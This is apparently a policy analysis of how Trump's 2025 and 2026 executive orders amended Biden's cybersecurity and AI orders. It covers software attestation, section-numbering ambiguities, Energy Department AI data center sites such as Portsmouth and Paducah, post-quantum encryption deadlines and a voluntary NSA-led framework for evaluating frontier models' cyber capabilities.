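Publishing the results would have let private buyers see which companies had passed. It would also have made a false or careless attestation much riskier for companies.

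Trump removed all five steps, which the White House called "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes." The steps were unproven because CISA had not begun the checks, and removing them meant that nobody would find out whether they worked.

Trump did not amend EO 14028, so the older attestation requirement continued, although the Congressional Research Service and CyberScoop both described the June order as ending it. The requirement ended on January 23, 2026, when OMB's director, Vought (2026), rescinded M-22-18 and a companion memorandum in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. Vought criticized the old policy in almost the same words the White House had used in June. Each agency now decides for itself whether to use the attestation form or ask for a list of a program's components.

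The sharpest public argument came after this second decision, so it was mostly about the older form. Leiserson told Cybersecurity Dive that ending the process without a replacement was "an unequivocal step backward." He argued that a signed form made it easier to bring a claim against a company that broke its promises, and that government pressure improved software for other customers too. Allan Friedman, a former CISA adviser, said the common form helped agencies without the resources to design their own checks and saved companies from dozens of different requirements. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis called the decision "idiocy."

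Software companies' representatives welcomed it. Gordon Bitko of the Information Technology Industry Council preferred a risk-based approach over detailed mandates. Henry Young of the Business Software Alliance said agencies had found the form hard to apply consistently and that it took resources away from real security work.

They also disagreed about how burdensome the form was. Leiserson said it took about three hours to fill in. Ari Schwartz, of the law firm Venable, pointed out that companies with many products and versions still faced a lot of paperwork, and that some agencies had asked for attestations on products long past the end of their life. Lewis thought the companies' real worry was liability for false statements.

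Inconsistency is a fair criticism of the old system but a weak argument for leaving everything to individual agencies. Biden's plan to collect the forms at CISA might have reduced the inconsistency. Bitko himself warned against a patchwork of agency rules, and Schwartz said this could increase the burden on companies without improving security. Neither side offered figures on whether attestations had made software safer.

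### Which "section 7" did Trump replace?

EO 14306 is hard to apply because Trump renumbered parts of EO 14144 but did not use the new numbers consistently. He removed section 5, on digital identity, so the AI section moved from 6 to 5. "Aligning Policy to Practice", which contained the minimum security practices, moved from 7 to 6, and the section on national security systems moved from 8 to 7.

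When Trump replaced the AI section, he gave both its old and new numbers. He then replaced "section 7" without saying which numbering he meant. Under the new numbering, that would delete the section on national security systems and leave Biden's minimum security practices in place. The replacement text is headed "Aligning Policy to Practice", so he almost certainly meant the old section 7, and Kim and Rubin read it that way. The new text is still numbered section 7, though it should now be section 6.

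The amended order exempts national security systems from "sections 1 through 7." If the renumbering is taken literally, section 7 contains the rules written for those systems, so the order would exempt them from those rules.

The same problem affects "subsection 2(c)", with more practical consequences. In Biden's order, 2(c) covered the SSDF. Under the new numbering, 2(c) instructs CISA and OMB to advise agencies on the security of open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. *EO 14144 diff from Biden vs. Trump's amendements from 2025-06-06* (jschauma, 2025), a line-by-line comparison on the code-sharing site GitHub, uses the new numbering, so it removes the open-source instruction and keeps Biden's plan to make SSDF practices binding.

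Davis Wright Tremaine and Jenner & Block both conclude the opposite, and their reading makes more sense. The replacement text is about the SSDF, and Trump separately deleted the first sentence of the open-source instruction, which would have been pointless if he meant to delete all of it.

Some of the deadlines are also uncertain. Trump gave officials one year from "the date of this order" to take steps toward requiring the Cyber Trust Mark. He inserted those words into EO 14144, which Biden signed on January 16, 2025, so the year could have ended on January 16, 2026. *President Trump’s Cyber Mandate* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, counts from Trump's amendment instead and gives June 6, 2026. The AI duties don't have this ambiguity because Trump set calendar dates for them.

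## What had been carried out by December 2026?

By early December 2026 the Energy Department had chosen developers for data centers at three of its sites. None of the centers was running, and only one project had begun earthwork. NIST and CISA had published several of the documents that EO 14144 still required, some of them late. In June 2026 Trump signed two more orders that restored part of what he had cut from EO 14144 a year earlier.

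### Federal land while Biden's order was in force

EO 14141 stayed in force for the first six months of Trump's term. In April 2025 the Energy Department named 16 of its sites as possible locations for AI data centers and asked companies for information to help it choose among the sites.

Biden wanted the Department of Energy to identify suitable sites by February 28, 2025. The department may have met that deadline without telling the public, but it missed the next two, which were to invite bids by March 31 and announce winners by June 30. Its April document only asked for information. The first call for proposals under Trump came on September 8, according to the department's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). Trump had already revoked the order by then.

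On July 24, 2025, the day after the revocation, the Department of Energy picked four of the 16 sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) credits Trump's new permitting order and two of his earlier orders on energy, but does not mention Biden's. The department had been working on the choice since April, so an order signed the day before can't have started it. It is harder to tell whether Biden's deadlines sped up the work, because Trump had said in January that he wanted federal land opened, and the department continued without a pause after EO 14141 was revoked.

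The Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five bases in October 2025, more than six months after Biden's deadline for inviting bids.

### What happened at each site

The largest project is at the Energy Department's Portsmouth site in Ohio, which was not among the four sites chosen in July 2025. The sizes below are in gigawatts (1 GW = 1,000 MW).

| Site | Planned data center | Planned power | Latest stage |
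|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10 GW | 10 GW, of which 9.2 GW gas | Grading starting in November 2026; first capacity expected in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW | 2 GW gas, plus batteries | Developer chosen July 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 GW | About 2 GW, gas at first and nuclear later | Lease talks announced July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None agreed | None agreed | Proposals turned down for now, August 2026 |
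| Idaho National Laboratory | Open to proposals | Preference for new kinds of generation and storage | First applications due November 2025 |

Idaho offered by far the most land, about 44,000 acres, roughly the area of Washington, D.C. The department said it would favor bids that combined data centers with technologies such as advanced reactors, geothermal plants and underground thermal storage. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported that the department planned to choose companies by December 19, 2025, and to keep accepting applications after the first round.

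Idaho's applicants would have to pay for their projects, arrange their own grid connections and take everything down at the end. Biden had put similar terms into his leases. Trump's order did not require these terms, but the department asked for them.

The government offered ten tracts totaling 3,103 acres at Savannah River, with proposals due on December 5, 2025 (Nuclear News, *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers*, 2025). The site belongs partly to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. In July 2026, NNSA picked Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease in phases (NNSA, 2026). It said the selection was not a final award and that the project still needed permits and safety and security reviews.

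In August 2026, a Department of Energy spokesman said the department was turning down companies' proposals for data centers at Oak Ridge for now to concentrate on Portsmouth and Paducah (Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*). He gave no other reason and did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later. The department had offered 95 acres near the national laboratory and 150 acres at a former uranium enrichment complex, 83 of them inside a national historical park.

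Paducah is another former enrichment plant, on about 3,550 acres. The department expects the cleanup to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). The department chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and run the data center, and the power company NextEra to build the gas plants and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion. Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the power supply agreement.

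### Portsmouth, where most of the buildings are off federal land

SB Energy, part of Japan's SoftBank group, is developing the Portsmouth project. Its planned 10 GW would be enough for about 7.5 million homes, using the rule of thumb of 750,000 homes per GW. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) says Japan is putting $33.3 billion into the gas plants under a trade agreement, and that SB Energy is spending $4.2 billion on transmission lines with the utility AEP Ohio.

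Cabinet members and executives held a groundbreaking ceremony there on March 20, 2026 (Department of Energy, 2026). Two weeks later, the Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) described the project as being on "leased land". But in August, five months after the ceremony, the department's spokesman at Oak Ridge told Pounds that the department was still working to complete and sign the Portsmouth lease.

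By then the project had also spread well beyond the federal site. Forster (2026) reported for the local public broadcaster, in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*, that SB Energy applied in the spring for a state permit to build on private land nearby. The current plan has 17 data centers. Only two are on the federal reservation, according to WKKJ's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026), and one of those is a smaller building.

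OpenAI announced in August that it would lease most of the campus (Forster 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). Its agreement with SB Energy is for 20 years. The county is negotiating separately for payments of about $3 billion to $4 billion if all 17 buildings are built, but the terms it published in November are not binding.

The permits are behind schedule despite federal priority. SB Energy needs permission from the Army Corps of Engineers to disturb streams and wetlands. In late September the federal Permitting Council, which tracks permits for large projects, said the Corps' decision would be late because the company had changed the project area to avoid a cultural site. *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026) reports that the private land in the application has shrunk from more than 1,000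 acres to less than 500. SB Energy said it had several reasons for dropping the parcels and still planned 10 GW in total. In mid-November it was starting to grade a limited area away from waterways, and it expected to begin building the first 800 MW before the end of the year.

Biden's targets were to start construction by January 1, 2026, and reach full capacity by the end of 2027. Portsmouth, the most advanced of the three projects, will miss both. Part of the delay arose because the Energy Department invited its first bids more than five months after Biden's deadline. The rest suggests that leases, utilities and wetlands take time whatever a president asks of the developer. Dropping Biden's conditions was not enough to meet his dates, though keeping them might have added further delay.

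All three developers plan to add new power generation, as Biden wanted, but it will mostly be gas, at least at first. The department's announcements don't mention carbon capture, so the gas plants would probably have failed his clean-power test. At Portsmouth, the planned generation equals the planned size of the data centers, so a campus running at full load would leave little power for the grid, although SB Energy has promised to share any excess.

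### The tasks left in EO 14144

NIST had the most remaining tasks. NIST's *Executive Order 14306* (2025) lists among the agency's duties the SSDF update, an industry consortium to demonstrate the framework's practices, guidance on installing software patches, and guidelines on how cloud companies protect the keys and tokens that unlock customers' data. NIST also had to help test "rules as code", or publishing cybersecurity policy in a form that computers can read.

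NIST published the patching guidance first, in August 2025, as an update to its main catalog of security controls, after taking comments on a draft until August 5. It released a draft of the new SSDF in mid-December, about two weeks after the deadline. A government shutdown had closed much of the agency for six weeks that autumn, which may explain the delay.

The SSDF update mattered less to software companies than Biden had intended, because OMB ended the general attestation requirement in January 2026, before the final version was due.

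CISA's list of products with post-quantum encryption was due on December 1, 2025, and appeared in January 2026. It lists types of products rather than brands. With Biden's purchasing rule gone, the list at first helped only agencies that chose to buy these products.

Agencies had two AI duties, sharing datasets and handling AI flaws, both due on November 1, 2025, during the government shutdown. Outsiders can't easily tell whether agencies finished, because the order doesn't require a public report on either duty. The exceptions to the dataset duty are wide enough that an agency could release nothing new and still argue that it had complied.

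Device makers don't need the Cyber Trust Mark label to sell to agencies until January 4, 2027. UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to administer the label, withdrew from that role in December 2025, which set back preparations.

### The June 2026 order on encryption

Trump signed EO 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, on June 2, 2026, and EO 14412, on encryption, on June 22. Neither mentions EO 14144 or EO 14306, so the amended text of EO 14144 is still in force. The new orders supersede it only where their instructions address the same subjects, mainly encryption.

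In EO 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave OMB 90 days to issue guidance requiring agencies to use post-quantum cryptography for key establishment by December 31, 2030, and for digital signatures by December 31, 2031. Key establishment is more urgent because spies can already collect encrypted messages to decrypt once a powerful quantum computer exists, whereas nobody can use such a computer to forge signatures until then.

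The deadlines apply to "high value assets" and to systems where a breach would do the most damage. They exclude national security systems. The National Security Agency (NSA) will report each year on the progress of those systems.

This restores much of what Trump had removed in June 2025. Biden's instruction on key establishment covered more systems but had no final date, so an agency with old equipment could have waited indefinitely. EO 14412 requires agencies to replace or upgrade equipment that would keep their most sensitive systems from meeting the deadline. The State Department also has to encourage other countries to adopt NIST's algorithms, as Biden's version required.

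Trump went further than Biden on some points:

- Each agency had to name an official to lead its move to PQC within 30 days.
- NIST must begin a trial migration of some of its own systems by December 19, 2026, and finish it by the end of 2027.
- The council that writes federal purchasing rules must propose, also by December 19, that certain contractors follow NIST's encryption standards by the end of 2030.
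- By March 19, 2027, the council must propose that those contractors have a policy for receiving reports of security flaws, including weak encryption.

The last two items seem inconsistent with the 2025 amendments, in which Trump removed most of the new demands on contractors. They are also not close to taking effect, because the council only has to propose rules by those dates.

Two parts of EO 14144 still matter alongside the new order. The January 2030 deadline for TLS 1.3 will help agencies meet the later deadline for key establishment. CISA's product list, which had lost most of its purpose, is useful again to agencies planning purchases.

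### The June 2026 order on AI and cyber defense

EO 14409 returns to the use of AI to protect computer networks, a subject Trump had largely cut from EO 14144. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave CISA 30 days to issue directives on defending civilian agencies, expand programs that provide AI tools for defense, and make such tools easier for local governments, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities to get. It also gave OMB 30 days to look for grant money for people developing AI that detects vulnerabilities.

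Trump also told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with the voluntary participation of AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. It is meant to coordinate software scans so that groups don't duplicate or obstruct one another's work, and then to confirm the flaws they find, decide which are most urgent and distribute patches.

The clearinghouse resembles the energy pilot that Trump removed in 2025, which could have used AI to find flaws and install patches automatically. The clearinghouse is meant to serve many industries instead of one, but the order includes much less about testing whether the AI tools work.

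The clearinghouse deals with flaws in software of every kind and does not replace the AI duties left in EO 14144. One of those duties concerns flaws in AI systems themselves, such as a weakness that lets an attacker take control of a chatbot. An agency that discovers a flaw in its own AI model would still handle it under EO 14144, and might also report it to the clearinghouse.

Funding may be a problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published a week after the 30-day deadline, noted that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for the clearinghouse. It also warned that gathering sensitive details about models and threats in federal systems could make those systems a target. It said some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's revoked EO 14110.

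Three days after EO 14409, Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that told defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI, which could include joint testing and technical help. Biden had wanted to write security standards into the leases for data centers on federal land. NSPM-11 addresses the same danger, and its help is not limited to federal land, but the Congressional Research Service describes the work as cooperation with companies.

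### Testing by lease and testing by invitation

Biden would have made evaluation of AI models a condition of using federal land. Trump's order gave officials 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to design a voluntary framework for developers to have their models evaluated.

| | Leases under EO 14141 | Framework under EO 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that own or run frontier data centers on federal land | Any that volunteer |
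| Models covered | Frontier models at the site | Models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold |
| Risks examined | National security and other significant risks | Mainly cyber capabilities |
| Lead body | AI Safety Institute | NSA, Treasury and CISA, consulting NIST |
| If a company refuses | No lease, unless officials waive the term | No penalty in the order |

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides, using classified tests of what the model can do in cyber operations. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. Those partners could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before its wider release. The order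 expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory license or approval for new models.

Biden's version would have applied only to companies that wanted federal land, though it looks stronger on paper because it would have bound any company that signed a lease. No data center was running on the Energy Department's sites by December 2026, so it would probably not have covered any model by then. Even at Portsmouth, OpenAI could have trained its models in one of the 15 buildings outside the reservation. Trump's framework can apply to a model wherever a company trains it.

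Developers can opt out of the review, which weakens it. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if large companies decline, if the NSA defines covered models too narrowly or if the review is too short to find the risks. The review is also limited by its focus on cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not meet the threshold for review, though officials might still examine it under separate voluntary agreements between AI companies and NIST. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, handles those agreements.

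Companies still have reasons to join. They would work more closely with defense and civilian agencies and have a say in who gets early access, although they might face probing questions about how they built and trained their models. They also know that the government can act without their consent. The Congressional Research Service says the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer with a similar model might well prefer to show it to the NSA before release.
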